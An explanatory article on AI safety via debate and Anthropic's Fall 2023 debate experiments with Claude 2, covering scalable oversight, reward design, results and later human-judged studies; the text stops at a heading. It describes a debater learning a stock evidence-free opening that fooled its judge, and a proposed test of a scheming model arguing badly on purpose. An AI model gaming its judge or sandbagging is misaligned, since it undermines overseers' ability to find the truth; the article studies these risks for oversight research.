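# Anthropic's Fall 2023 debate progress update

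## AI safety via debate and Anthropic's plan in 2023

The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* is an informal research report by Ansh Radhakrishnan of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models. Radhakrishnan posted it on the forum LessWrong in late 2023, warning that the core of the text was already several months old. The report is about debate, a procedure in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge picks one. In Anthropic's experiments, the debaters and the judge were all Claude 2 models, and the debaters argued about texts that the judge could not read. Radhakrishnan listed human judges as a possible next step.

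### The problem of scalable oversight

Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot check directly. Developers train AI assistants partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The reward is commonly based on people's ratings of the system's answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael (2024) gives the example of a long report on public policy or scientific experiments. Raters who do not understand the science cannot give the feedback that would make the report more accurate, but they can still reward it for sounding right, which trains the system to produce reports that sound right.

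### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having a second AI system look for flaws in the first system's answers. In the proposed game, both debaters see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. The model trains through self-play, competing against a copy of itself, so its opponent improves whenever it does.

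Debate depends on the assumption that, in the words of Irving and colleagues, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If it holds, a debater does best by defending the true answer, because a capable opponent will expose a false one. Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting. They worried that people might keep their existing beliefs whatever the arguments, and conceded that training an AI system to be convincing sounds a lot like training it to deceive. Later evidence somewhat supports the assumption but is not conclusive. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that language models were most persuasive when they defended what they believed, but that arguing against their beliefs could lead them to produce more elaborate and higher-quality arguments.

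The theoretical case for debate is that it lets a weak judge check claims it could not check alone. For example, a judge may want to know how many primes lie below a number so large that the judge cannot count them. Alice gives a total, and also a count for each half of the range. The judge checks that the two counts add up to the total. If they do and the total is wrong, at least one of the counts must be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. The judge needs only some addition and one primality test to catch the error.

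Irving and colleagues generalized this. H stands for a judge who can only do quick computations, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If one system offers a statement x in support of its answer to a question q and nobody opposes it, the judge can verify claims of the form ∃x H(q, x), which means that some x satisfies the judge. These claims make up the complexity class NP. If an opponent can reply with y, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), so Alice needs a statement that survives every possible reply. Longer debates add more alternations between ∃ and ∀, and with perfect play they reach PSPACE, the class of all problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

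Language models in 2018 were too weak for testing debate in words, so the researchers used images of handwritten digits. Two programs, one assigned the true digit and the other a false one, took turns revealing single pixels to an image classifier. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels. When the programs chose the pixels, the true digit won 88.9% of the time.

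### Obfuscated arguments

Perfect play is a large assumption, because a debater with limited computing power may not know where the opponent has lied. In the prime-counting game, Bob has to know which half of the range Alice has lied about. In *Debate update*, a December 2020 report on debates between people about physics problems, Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters could exploit this limitation by building a long argument with a few false steps that neither side could locate. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but cannot point to the error. A judge who checks individual steps will nearly always find them sound, and so can hardly tell the argument from a correct one of similar length.

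Barnes and Christiano illustrate this obfuscated arguments problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number built to be hard to factor. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, arguing that there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater can show by other means that factors exist, but identifying which of the two claims is false would be a large step towards finding them. Barnes and Christiano did not think this trick would defeat debate, since a judge could learn to distrust it. They were more troubled by their physics debates, because they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they had been studying and saw no easy way to tell them from honest ones. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a protocol for this problem in which the second debater estimates the probability of each part of the argument and does not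 have to find the false part.

### The Anthropic-NYU agenda

Radhakrishnan's experiments belonged to a newer plan, which Samuel Bowman, of New York University (NYU) and Anthropic, and Tamera Lanham, of Anthropic, had drafted about nine months before the update. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk from that December, described the goal as a method for getting language models to answer factual questions that no human could otherwise answer. Bowman cared more about being able to trust the answers that came out than about getting an answer to every question. Radhakrishnan quotes six defining features from the draft, which in substance are these:

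- Two debaters, generally two copies of one language model, argue for the two possible answers to a question. The judge is generally a person and in some cases a model.
- Nobody imposes a structure on the debate. Its norms develop as the debaters learn what convinces the judge and the judge learns which norms lead to accurate decisions.
- The judge evaluates the whole argument, as one continuous transcript, and does not have to focus on a single decisive point.
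- The researchers train the judge extensively, on questions whose true answers they know.
- The debaters learn by self-play, at the same time as the judge.
- A debate can end undecided if neither side makes a complete and convincing case.

In the 2018 proposal, Irving and colleagues let the debaters choose their own answers, even the same one. They counted this as a safety advantage because no debater earns a reward for defending an assigned falsehood. The Anthropic-NYU plan instead assigns each debater an answer, and one of the two answers is wrong, so a model that argues both sides gets as much practice defending false answers as true ones. But assigning the answers also lets the researchers measure how often the judge finds the true one. Irving and colleagues had assigned the roles in their digit experiment for much the same reason.

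The 2018 game also confines the debaters to one line of argument. If Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday, Bob counters with Bali, and Alice then switches to Hawaii, she loses. This rule keeps debates short, but Bowman and Lanham dropped it to make the process less brittle. They accepted that some questions would then take enormous effort to resolve and others might become impossible. This seems reasonable for debaters that make careless mistakes, but the PSPACE argument supports the free-form version less strongly.

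Training the judge alongside the debaters is the more contentious change. In their digit experiment, Irving and colleagues trained the classifier beforehand and then left it fixed. They warned that joint training would be a particularly bad test of debate, because it relies on knowing the truth, and debate is meant for cases where the supervisor does not know it. Bowman and Lanham's judge learns from questions with known answers, so the plan works only if the judge's skill carries over to questions without known answers.

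Allowing debates to end undecided is a response to obfuscated arguments. A judge who can decline to decide does not have to reward a convoluted argument just because the honest debater could not refute it. However, true answers whose only justification is long and complicated will also go undecided. Accepting this limitation fits Bowman's preference for reliability. In 2018, Irving and colleagues had similarly wanted judges to reward a debater who admitted ignorance and could show that the ignorance was justified.

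### Evidence from human debates

Early results with people were discouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, used QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of around 5,000 words. They hired experienced writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer to each question, in at most 500 characters plus a few excerpts from the text. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds with the text. Some also saw the excerpts, and others saw both the excerpts and the arguments. The workers did best when they saw the excerpts but not the arguments, which had no clear benefit.

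One possible explanation was that the two sides had never answered each other. A follow-up by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues the same year, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a round of counter-arguments and gave a more carefully selected group of judges up to five minutes per decision. Judges who saw only the text and excerpts chose correctly 74.8% of the time. Those who also read the arguments were correct 72.8% of the time, and 72.2% after reading the counter-arguments. When the researchers changed the payments to encourage judges to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, the arguments again made no significant difference.

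*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, November 2023), from an NYU group that included Bowman, reported a better result. It also used hard QuALITY questions, cut to two answer choices, but in a hidden-passage task, where the debaters can read the story and the judge knows only what they quote or say about it. Nineteen people took part, twelve of them undergraduates from the university's debate team. In each turn a debater could write 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations that the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions, stated a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to stop. The judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability on the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. This score rewards honest probabilities and discourages long debates.

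As a baseline, the researchers introduced consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single adviser who has a 50% chance of having to argue for the wrong answer. They meant it as a worst-case version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a person also rates an expert system with no one to contradict it. The consultant had twice as much space per turn as a debater, so the judge received the same amount of text per round in both formats. The researchers ran both formats with human experts and with OpenAI's language model GPT-4, using human judges in every case.

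| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Quoted text that was repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 3% |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 2% |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 35% |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 26% |

Human debate's ten-point advantage over consultancy is narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the comparison was not fully controlled because the team added consultancy only in June, four months into data collection. The judges' errors suggest that an opponent helps because they can quote key evidence that a dishonest consultant withholds. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, and in 52% of all consultancies the judge got wrong, the judge had failed to extract the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

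The researchers found no significant difference between debate and consultancy with GPT-4. The model was a poor debater that often repeated quotations and engaged less with its opponent's points than people did. It was also a poor liar. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% when it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues infer that as debaters become more skilled, debate gets better and consultancy gets worse. Their figures point that way, but GPT-4's debates did not differ significantly from the human ones, and the model's training to be helpful and honest may account for some of its weakness as a liar. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) returned to AI debaters with human judges a few months later.

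It is also unclear why this study succeeded where the earlier ones failed, because Michael and colleagues changed several things at once. Debates could run as long as the judge wanted, the judge could question the debaters, and the judge could not skim the story instead of weighing the arguments. Michael and colleagues caution against comparing the studies' accuracy figures directly.

By late 2023, there was some evidence that debate could help a judge when skilled people did the arguing, but none from this work that it helped when a language model argued instead. In Anthropic's earlier attempts, models had failed to engage with their opponents and lacked the coherence to debate for several rounds, so Radhakrishnan limited each side to a single essay. Before anyone could test the larger promise of debate, the update had to establish whether models at Claude 2's level could be used for debate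 research at all.

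## How the 2023 experiment worked

Anthropic's debaters and judge were all versions of Claude 2, so Radhakrishnan used a hidden-passage task, like the one in the NYU study, to give the debaters more information than the judge. In the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan thought a gap in information was more likely to work with the models of the time than a gap in reasoning ability, though the latter would be closer to the problem that debate is supposed to solve.

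### The questions

The questions came from the QuALITY dataset. To build it, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired 22 writers, most of whom had degrees or experience in literature or teaching. Each writer read a whole passage and wrote ten questions about it, each with four possible answers. Other people then tried the questions, some with unlimited time to read the passage and others with 40 seconds to skim or search it and five more to choose an answer. About half of the final 6,737 questions count as hard, meaning that most of the readers with limited time got them wrong.

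Radhakrishnan cut the four answers to two, the correct one and the most plausible wrong one. The untimed readers had named the wrong answer they found most tempting, and the hurried readers' mistakes were further evidence of which was most plausible. A tempting wrong answer makes the judge's task harder and is easier for the dishonest debater to defend. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* later found that models assigned a wrong answer would often concede. They conceded less often with QuALITY's best wrong answers, because a long story usually contains lines that seem to support them.

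A judge who guesses is right half the time with two answers, compared with a quarter of the time with four. Radhakrishnan was unsure what else the change from four answers to two would do. Four answers would have meant four arguments, which would have given the judge more information about the passage. Radhakrishnan's best guess was that the judge would score lower overall with four answers but do better relative to some of the baselines.

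Radhakrishnan trained the models on 1,586 questions and held out 500, chosen at random, for testing. The total, 2,086, is exactly the size of QuALITY's development set, so Radhakrishnan probably used all of it, including the easier half. If so, the judge's instructions overstated the difficulty by describing every question as one that most hurried readers had missed. Some of the passages were non-fiction. One of the three debates that Radhakrishnan published is about a passage on how a president could conduct an affair in 1996, a topic on which general knowledge might help a judge. Khan and colleagues avoided this problem by using only science fiction.

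### Checking quotations

A judge who cannot see the passage cannot tell a real quotation from an invented one. Radhakrishnan therefore instructed the debaters to put markers around every quotation, and a program searched the passage for the exact text. The judge saw each quotation labelled as verified if the program found it and unverified if it did not. The judge was told to trust only verified quotations and warned that the arguments might mislead because they were meant to persuade.

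Debaters could quote as much as they liked, so in principle one could have copied out the entire passage, defeating the purpose of hiding it. Radhakrishnan was prepared to penalize excessive quoting, but the amount of quoted text stayed roughly constant during training.

The check was so strict that a harmless copying error got the same label as a fabrication. The second published debate shows the harm this can do. It is about Keith Laumer's *The Star-sent Knaves*, a science fiction story in which Dan and Blote travel in a "carrier", a ghostly flying cage that can pass through a roof. The question is whether Dan brought Blote in the carrier to a time machine factory or a prison, and the correct answer is the prison.

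The essay arguing for the factory contains a series of verified quotes. Dan finds a company called Time, Incorporated in a directory and tells Blote that it makes and sells time machines. When they arrive, Blote admires what looks like the assembly area and comments on the machines' "bar-type construction". Anyone who knows the right answer will see that Blote is looking at prison bars, but the essay presents the comment as confirmation that this is a factory.

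The key evidence in the essay for the prison is a passage in which Dan says "This is where they do time" and steers the carrier through a barred door, but the program marked it as unverified. The debater probably did not invent the passage, since the story does take the pair to a prison and even a small copying error would have failed the check, but a judge following the instructions had good reason to discount it. The essay's one verified quote shows Dan pointing out a building from the air, which fits either answer. The published transcript ends before the judge's verdict, so it is unclear whether the label changed the result.

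Khan and colleagues used a looser check that ignores capital letters and punctuation, so a quotation with a missing comma would still pass, though not one with a changed word. Neither version can detect a false interpretation of a real quotation, like the one about the bars. Even so, quotations seem to have been the most useful part of the arguments. In Khan and colleagues' tests, a GPT-4-Turbo judge did worse when debaters could not quote, and better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together.

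### One essay per side

Each debater wrote a single essay without seeing the other's. Models had struggled with longer debates at Anthropic, but Radhakrishnan hoped they could at least write a strong opening statement that also addressed the most obvious objections.

In the prison essay, the debater predicts that its opponent will cite Dan's talk of a time machine factory, and argues that Dan was only pretending the factory existed. But it does not anticipate the quotation about bar-type construction. In a second round, the debater could have replied that the bars belonged to cells, so that one of its opponent's best pieces of evidence would have supported the prison instead.

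Writing essays simultaneously also makes debate a different kind of game, because each debater has to guess what the other will say instead of responding to what they have already said. The theoretical argument from 2018 depends on taking turns, because the opponent has to see a statement before attacking its weakest point. Radhakrishnan thought the single-essay format kept many of debate's benefits, but expected to need several rounds eventually.

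Leaving out direct rebuttals was probably a small loss at the time. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a version of Llama 3, a small open model from Meta, to debate QuALITY questions. A model judge was just as accurate after one round, in which neither side could reply, as after two. Either the debaters were not producing meaningful rebuttals or the judge was not benefiting from them. This supports Radhakrishnan's choice as a practical matter, but that choice also meant the 2023 experiment could not test whether direct rebuttal helps a judge find the truth.

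The experiment left out other parts of the Anthropic-NYU agenda as well:

- The judge was a model, although the agenda generally called for a person.
- The judge could not question the debaters or take part in the debate.
- The judge had to choose an answer every time, so no debate could end undecided.

Radhakrishnan left out the option of an undecided debate mainly for simplicity, and considered it less important when the goal is good average performance rather than never making a mistake.

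### Tests without training

Reinforcement learning on a large model is slow and expensive, so Radhakrishnan first tested whether the set-up worked with existing models, without training them further. There were three requirements.

The first was that the debater could make a reasonable case for either answer. The main worries were that it would refuse to defend a wrong answer or reason in an obviously confused way.

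The second was that choosing more persuasive arguments would produce a stronger debater. Radhakrishnan tested this with best-of-N sampling, in which the debater writes N arguments for its answer and the one that makes a judge model most confident in that answer goes into the real debate. When comparing the arguments, the judge sees each one next to a dummy opposing argument, a single sentence that just asserts the other answer.

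Comparing each of eight arguments with each of eight opposing ones would take 64 judgements, while comparing them with the dummy takes eight per side. But almost any real argument beats a bare assertion, so the scores have to separate arguments that both won easily. In an example from Khan and colleagues, who used a similar dummy, one argument left the scoring model 99.98% confident in the debater's answer and another left it about 95% confident. Radhakrishnan still found that the method worked well.

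To measure the debaters' strength, Radhakrishnan ran a round-robin tournament, in which every debater faced every other. Claude 2 with one sample per argument counted as one debater, for example, and Claude 2 with the best of eight as another. A debater won when the judge picked its answer. The win counts produced Elo ratings, a system that originated in chess. Khan and colleagues give the standard formula. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should beat the second with probability

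1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

Equal ratings give each debater a 50% chance of winning. If the first debater is 100 points ahead, the exponent is −0.25 and its chance of winning is about 64%. Khan and colleagues chose the ratings that best predicted the win rates they observed. Only the difference between two ratings is meaningful. The ratings can be computed without knowing the correct answers, so Elo measures how persuasive a debater is, whether or not it is right.

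If best-of-N worked, a debater's rating would rise steadily with N. In a discussion below the update, Radhakrishnan agreed that this test was mainly a sanity check, because the judge that selected the arguments also decided the debates. A rise would show that the shortcut with the dummy was sound and that Claude 2 could produce arguments of varying persuasiveness, which reinforcement learning could build on.

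The third requirement was that a judge with the essays do better than a blind judge, which sees only the question and the two answers, even if the blind judge could reason in writing before answering. Radhakrishnan did not expect the judge with essays to match one that had read the passage, at least not without training. The tests went roughly as hoped, and Radhakrishnan moved on to reinforcement learning.

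### Rewarding the debater

In the next stage, one model wrote both essays for each question, with one prompt asking it to defend answer A and another asking it to defend answer B. The judge then read the question, the answers and both essays. Its prompt ended just before the letter in a sentence stating the correct answer, so the next piece of text had to be "A" or "B".

Before a language model produces its next piece of text, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every option. Higher logits mean higher probabilities, but a logit can be any number, positive or negative. What matters is the difference between them. If the judge's logits for the two answers are l(A) and l(B), and other options are ignored, its probability for A is

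1 / (1 + e^(−(l(A) − l(B)))).

Each essay's reward was the judge's logit for the answer it defended minus the logit for the other answer, so the essay for A received l(A) − l(B) and the essay for B received l(B) − l(A). If the logit for A is higher by 1, the judge is about 73% confident in A, the essay for A gets +1, and the essay for B gets −1. The two rewards always add up to zero, but the model still learns from them because training here makes it more likely to write essays like the one for A and less likely to write essays like the one for B. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so an essay for the wrong answer gets the same reward as an equally persuasive essay for the right one.

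A reward based on logits keeps growing when the judge is already almost certain. Raising the judge's confidence from 50% to 73% adds about 1 to the reward, and so does raising it from 95% to 98%. If the reward were the probability itself, the second improvement would add much less than the first. When Arnesen and colleagues later compared rewards in their own training method, a debater trained on the equivalent of Radhakrishnan's reward won 42% of its debates against one trained on the judge's plain confidence. The simpler reward was at least as good in their case, but they used a different model and training algorithm, so this does not show that it would have been better in Radhakrishnan's experiment.

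Radhakrishnan at first added a second reward from a preference model, which predicts how much people would like a piece of writing. This reward could presumably discourage essays that swayed the judge but read badly. Further experiments showed it was unnecessary, since training on the judge's logits alone gave similar results.

### Training the judge as well

The last stage trained the judge and the debater together. The debater's training stayed the same. On a random share of the questions, the judge also learned after the debate to produce the letter of the correct answer, given the question, the answers and both essays. This is supervised learning, in which a model imitates the correct response instead of trying different responses to earn a reward. Bowman described the process as alternating between improving the judge and improving the debaters.

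The judge therefore learned to be right, while the debater learned to persuade the judge. The researchers hoped that a better judge would be harder to persuade with bad arguments, which would push the debater towards better ones. They also trained the judge because the debater had picked up stylistic tricks in early runs against an untrained judge.

A trained judge might improve for reasons unrelated to debate, such as memorizing answers or noticing that correct answers in QuALITY tend to have a certain style. To control for this, Radhakrishnan trained a blind judge on the same questions and correct answers, but without the essays. If only the judge that read the essays improved on the 500 held-out questions, the improvement had to come from the essays. But this comparison cannot show what the judge learned from them. It might have become better at weighing evidence or learned to recognize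 how this debater wrote when defending a wrong answer.

Joint training also needs the correct answers, which is why Irving and colleagues objected to it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of debates about mathematics, kept the judge unchanged throughout training and used the correct answers only to measure the results. Radhakrishnan tested whether the judge's skill carried over to held-out questions, but these were of the same kind and from the same dataset.

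## What the 2023 experiment found and where it fell short

Over 50 steps of training, the debater became more persuasive and the judge became more accurate on the 500 held-out questions. The results in the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* suggest that the judge improved mainly because it was learning from the correct answers, rather than because the debater's arguments got better.

### Stronger debaters

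Debaters from later in training won more often than earlier ones. Choosing the best of N essays also raised a debater's Elo rating. The two gains added together, so the strongest debater combined all 50 training steps with the best of 16 essays. Bowman put the improvement at about 100 Elo points, which means a win rate of about 64% against an unoptimized debater if each defended the correct answer equally often.

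The gain from best-of-N was mainly a sanity check, and arguments that persuade one judge may not persuade another. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) found that choosing arguments this way can overfit to the judge. Radhakrishnan did not report a test with an unrelated judge, but Arnesen and colleagues later included one in their study.

The evidence that the arguments themselves improved is weak. Radhakrishnan read about 30 debates without knowing which version of the model had written them, and concluded that the debater was learning to find the best line of argument and the best evidence for each answer. Bowman had a similar impression. But the blind reading was one person's rough assessment, and the only published debates come from the strongest debater, so outsiders cannot compare them with earlier debates.

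Those debates still contain obvious mistakes. In one about whether a character called Johnny is amused by an old woman, Mrs. Perkins, the debater quotes the same line, in which Johnny laughs, as his reaction to two different events. In the debate about presidential affairs, the debater describes a plan in which Secret Service agents check the president's visitor, then supports it with a quotation about the only strategy that "cuts out the Secret Service". Both essays defend the correct answer, and the program had marked all of these quotations as verified.

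### The judge's accuracy

Radhakrishnan tested the judge and the blind judge at three points in training. In the debates, each debater faced a copy of itself.

| Training step | Judge with essays | Blind judge | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% | 5.9 |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% | 8.7 |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% | 10.7 |

Only the judge with essays improved, so the essays must have contained something useful, and the judge got better at using it.

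The blind judge's score is also well above the 50% expected from guessing, possibly because some answers sounded more plausible or because Claude 2 knew some of the stories, which are available online. By the end of training, the judge with essays made about a third fewer errors than the blind judge, compared with just under a fifth fewer at the start. Bowman acknowledged that the absolute scores were "still not great".

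Radhakrishnan gave no margins of error. For a score p on 500 questions, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/500), or about 4 points when p is near 75%. The final 10.7-point gap between the judges is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

The judge's own improvement of 4.6 points is less certain, because it amounts to only about 23 more correct answers out of 500. Radhakrishnan tested both versions on the same questions, which removes some of the noise. With separate sets of questions, the margin of error on the difference would be about 5.3 points, and the improvement could be chance. With the same questions, even if there was only one debate per question, the improvement would be statistically significant as long as the judge switched between right and wrong on no more than about a quarter of them. The improvement is probably real, but the 1.6-point rise over the first 25 steps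 is too small to interpret.

### Why the judge improved

For debate to work on more capable AI systems, stronger debaters should make the judge more accurate, or at least no less accurate. Michael describes a rising trend as evidence that it is safe to keep optimizing. Radhakrishnan looked for this trend by plotting each judge's accuracy against the debaters' Elo rating, with both sides equally strong. The hope was that accuracy would rise, perhaps most steeply for the most trained judge, but there was no strong effect. Radhakrishnan thought the models' limited abilities were a more likely explanation than a problem with debate, but the experiment could not distinguish between the two.

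The accuracy table also suggests that training the judge improved its accuracy. Radhakrishnan averaged each judge's score over all the debaters, weak and strong, so the scores rose because the judge changed, not because later judges read better essays. However, the judge may have learned more because the debater was improving at the same time. Testing this would require training a judge the same way on essays from a fixed debater, and Radhakrishnan reported no such run.

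The judge's accuracy depended heavily on which side had the stronger debater. Radhakrishnan compared debates with different Elo gaps between the honest debater, who defended the correct answer, and the dishonest one. Ideally, the judge would find the truth even when the dishonest debater was much stronger. The gap affected the judge from step 50 notably less than the earlier versions.

Radhakrishnan published this result only as a graph, but the Elo formula can be used to estimate its possible size. If a judge is right 77.7% of the time when the debaters are equally strong, defending the truth gives a debater an advantage of about 217 Elo points. An opponent 100 points stronger would reduce that advantage to 117 points and the judge's accuracy to about 66%, roughly the blind judge's score. For the untrained judge, the same calculation gives an accuracy of about 60%.

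These findings help explain two seemingly contradictory descriptions of the experiment. In December 2023, Bowman called the results "pretty encouraging" and stressed that the system produced more true answers even as the dishonest debater became more effective. Less than a year later, Arnesen and colleagues wrote that earlier work on training debaters had "failed to show significant increases in evaluator accuracy", citing only Radhakrishnan.

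Bowman was describing the whole system, including a judge that learned from the correct answers. Arnesen and colleagues wanted to know whether training the debaters helps the judge, and they never trained their judge on their debaters' arguments. The 2023 results support Bowman's description of the system but don't clearly show that training the debaters helped. It is somewhat reassuring that the judge did not become noticeably less accurate when the debaters practised defending wrong answers, at least over 50 steps.

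### Stock phrases

In early runs, before Radhakrishnan began training the judge as well, the debater learned to open its essays for wrong answers with a stock opening. It conceded that the correct answer "might appear to be correct" at first glance, then asserted that the passage better supported the other one. The judge favored this opening even though it contains no evidence. This is a simple case of judge hacking, which means exploiting the judge's weaknesses to win its approval instead of giving better answers or evidence.

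Radhakrishnan found that training the judge alongside the debater made the problem disappear. This is probably because a judge that learns from correct answers can discover that essays opening with the phrase tend to be wrong, and the debater then loses by using it. Some of the judge's improvement may therefore have come from spotting verbal habits.

This remedy requires the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues later found that debate training can reduce judge hacking without this remedy, at least in mathematics.

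A commenter asked whether the debater had begun to write in ways people could not understand, such as text that happens to fool the judge model. Radhakrishnan had seen nothing like that but did not rule out that further training could lead to it.

People may have exploitable weaknesses too. After Bowman's talk, an audience member objected that debaters could learn to hide their mistakes in the blind spots of human judges. Bowman expected that a careful judge would stop falling for a fallacy after losing to it several times and having someone point it out. Bowman conceded that "none of this works" if some flaws in human reasoning survive any amount of such training.

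### Missing comparisons

The comparison with the blind judge shows that the essays helped, but not that the judge needed two opposing debaters. To show that, Radhakrishnan would have needed a consultancy baseline like the one in the NYU study.

The omission matters more because neither debater saw the other's essay. Arnesen and colleagues later compared debate with a similar baseline, in which the judge reads both sides but the advisers never see each other's arguments. The main difference is that they trained their advisers to persuade a judge who heard only one side. Radhakrishnan's debater had to beat a rival essay, so it had more reason to anticipate objections.

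People did not judge any of the debates. Bowman thought language models were probably a good substitute for human judges during training, but the experiment did not test this.

All the results also came from a single dataset. Radhakrishnan considered the shortage of tasks and data the biggest obstacle to better performance, and said that adding more would greatly increase confidence in the results. QuALITY is poorly suited to long debates because, as Bowman pointed out, the debaters' quotations would eventually add up to the whole story.

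### Proposed next steps

Radhakrishnan concluded that the method showed promise in a simple, constrained setting, probably enough for Anthropic to pursue other parts of its plan. The most important next step was to find more tasks and use them for "sandwiching" evaluations.

The term comes from Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Researchers choose a task that a model does better than one group of people but worse than another, then look for a way to help the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgements.

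*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses Cotra's example of medical advice. People without medical training try to get reliable advice from a language model, without consulting doctors or the medical literature. Doctors take part only at the end, to evaluate the result. The experiment imitates a future in which AI systems know more than any available expert, but the doctors' evaluation lets researchers find out whether the supervision worked.

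In their own experiment, Bowman and colleagues used questions with known answers instead of experts. People who could chat with an unreliable model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. Ordinary conversation with a model is therefore another baseline that debate should have to beat.

Radhakrishnan's experiment was already close to this, except that the judge had trained on the same kind of questions. Radhakrishnan proposed a more demanding version:

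1. Collect a set of tasks with reliable answers, supplied by experts if necessary.
2. Train a debater on all of these tasks while teaching the judge to evaluate its arguments, using the correct answers.
3. Check that both improve on held-out questions from the same tasks.
4. Move to a new task, also with known answers, and freeze the judge so that it learns nothing more. Continue training a debater through self-play, probably using a separate model from the one trained on the earlier tasks.
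5. See whether the judge comes to give reliably good answers as the arguments get stronger.

Freezing the judge would make the test more like debate's intended use. Any improvement on the new task would have to come from the debater, since only the debater would still be learning. The test would also be harder for the judge, which could no longer adapt if the debater found a new stock phrase. Bowman called this kind of transfer between subjects "a big open question".

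Some of the new tasks would again hide information from the judge, and in others a less capable model would judge a more capable one. Bowman hoped to use GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that scientists from other fields answer poorly even after half an hour or more with Google. GPT-4 scored 39% on it with a search engine, and Bowman expected to wait for better models before running debates on it.

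Radhakrishnan also proposed having people judge debates between models, and perhaps debate against the models to see whether training could bring them to or above the level of human debaters. Future judges would probably be able to leave a debate undecided. A dishonest debater would then need to make a sufficient case of its own, and could not win just because the honest debater had argued badly. This would also make the honest debater's job harder, but Radhakrishnan was willing to accept that because debate already assumes the truth has an advantage.

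The last proposal, inspired by the AI safety researchers Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, was to test whether debate still works if the models are already scheming against their developers. When one model argues both sides in good faith, the debaters should be about equally strong. But a scheming model could deliberately argue badly for the correct answer, creating the kind of mismatch in strength that had seriously reduced the judge's accuracy in 2023.

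## Human judges and later debate training, 2024 to 2026

Researchers elsewhere were already studying Radhakrishnan's idea of having people judge debates between models. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* appeared in February 2024, a few months after the update, and according to Michael it won a best paper award at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

Khan and colleagues describe Anthropic's update as concurrent work that differed from theirs in three ways: it used single-turn debates, focused on training debaters by reinforcement learning, and had no human judges. Radhakrishnan and Bowman are co-authors of Khan's paper, credited with advising on the research. Khan and colleagues describe their quotation check as similar to Radhakrishnan's, and the update acknowledges help from Khan and several co-authors.

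### Debates between models, judged by people

Khan and colleagues used the hidden-passage task with two answer choices. In each of three rounds, both debaters wrote at the same time, and from the second round on they could read and attack each other's earlier arguments. A debater had 150 words per argument and a consultant had 300, so the judge read at most 900 words either way. The limit also kept model judges from favouring whichever side wrote more. In the main tests, the debaters were two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, each submitting the best of 16 arguments.

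The researchers recruited 30 people as judges and kept 21 after a training phase and a test. They selected judges who agreed with one another and gave good explanations, so the selection did not depend on knowing the correct answers. Each judge then received 47 questions, each about a different story, and no feedback on the results.

| Judge | Debate | Consultancy | No help |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
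| Language model | 76% | 54% | 48% |

The human judges came close to the 89% that people score on hard QuALITY questions when they can read the story. Readers would probably have scored higher than 89% on the questions used here, because Khan and colleagues kept only those that every untimed reader had answered correctly. A model judge with access to the story scored 92.5%, so the model judge still scored about 17 points lower when the text was hidden.

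In half of the debates and consultancies, the human judges could ask questions or comment after each round. This made no difference to their accuracy in debate, which surprised the researchers. This result makes it less likely that the judges' ability to question debaters explains the NYU study's success, although the debaters in that study were people and may have given more useful replies.

The judges' confidence predicted their accuracy. In the non-interactive debates, judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. This supports the Anthropic-NYU plan to let some debates end undecided. When judges were wrong, it was most often because the honest debater had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

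### Why 76% and 77.7% are not comparable

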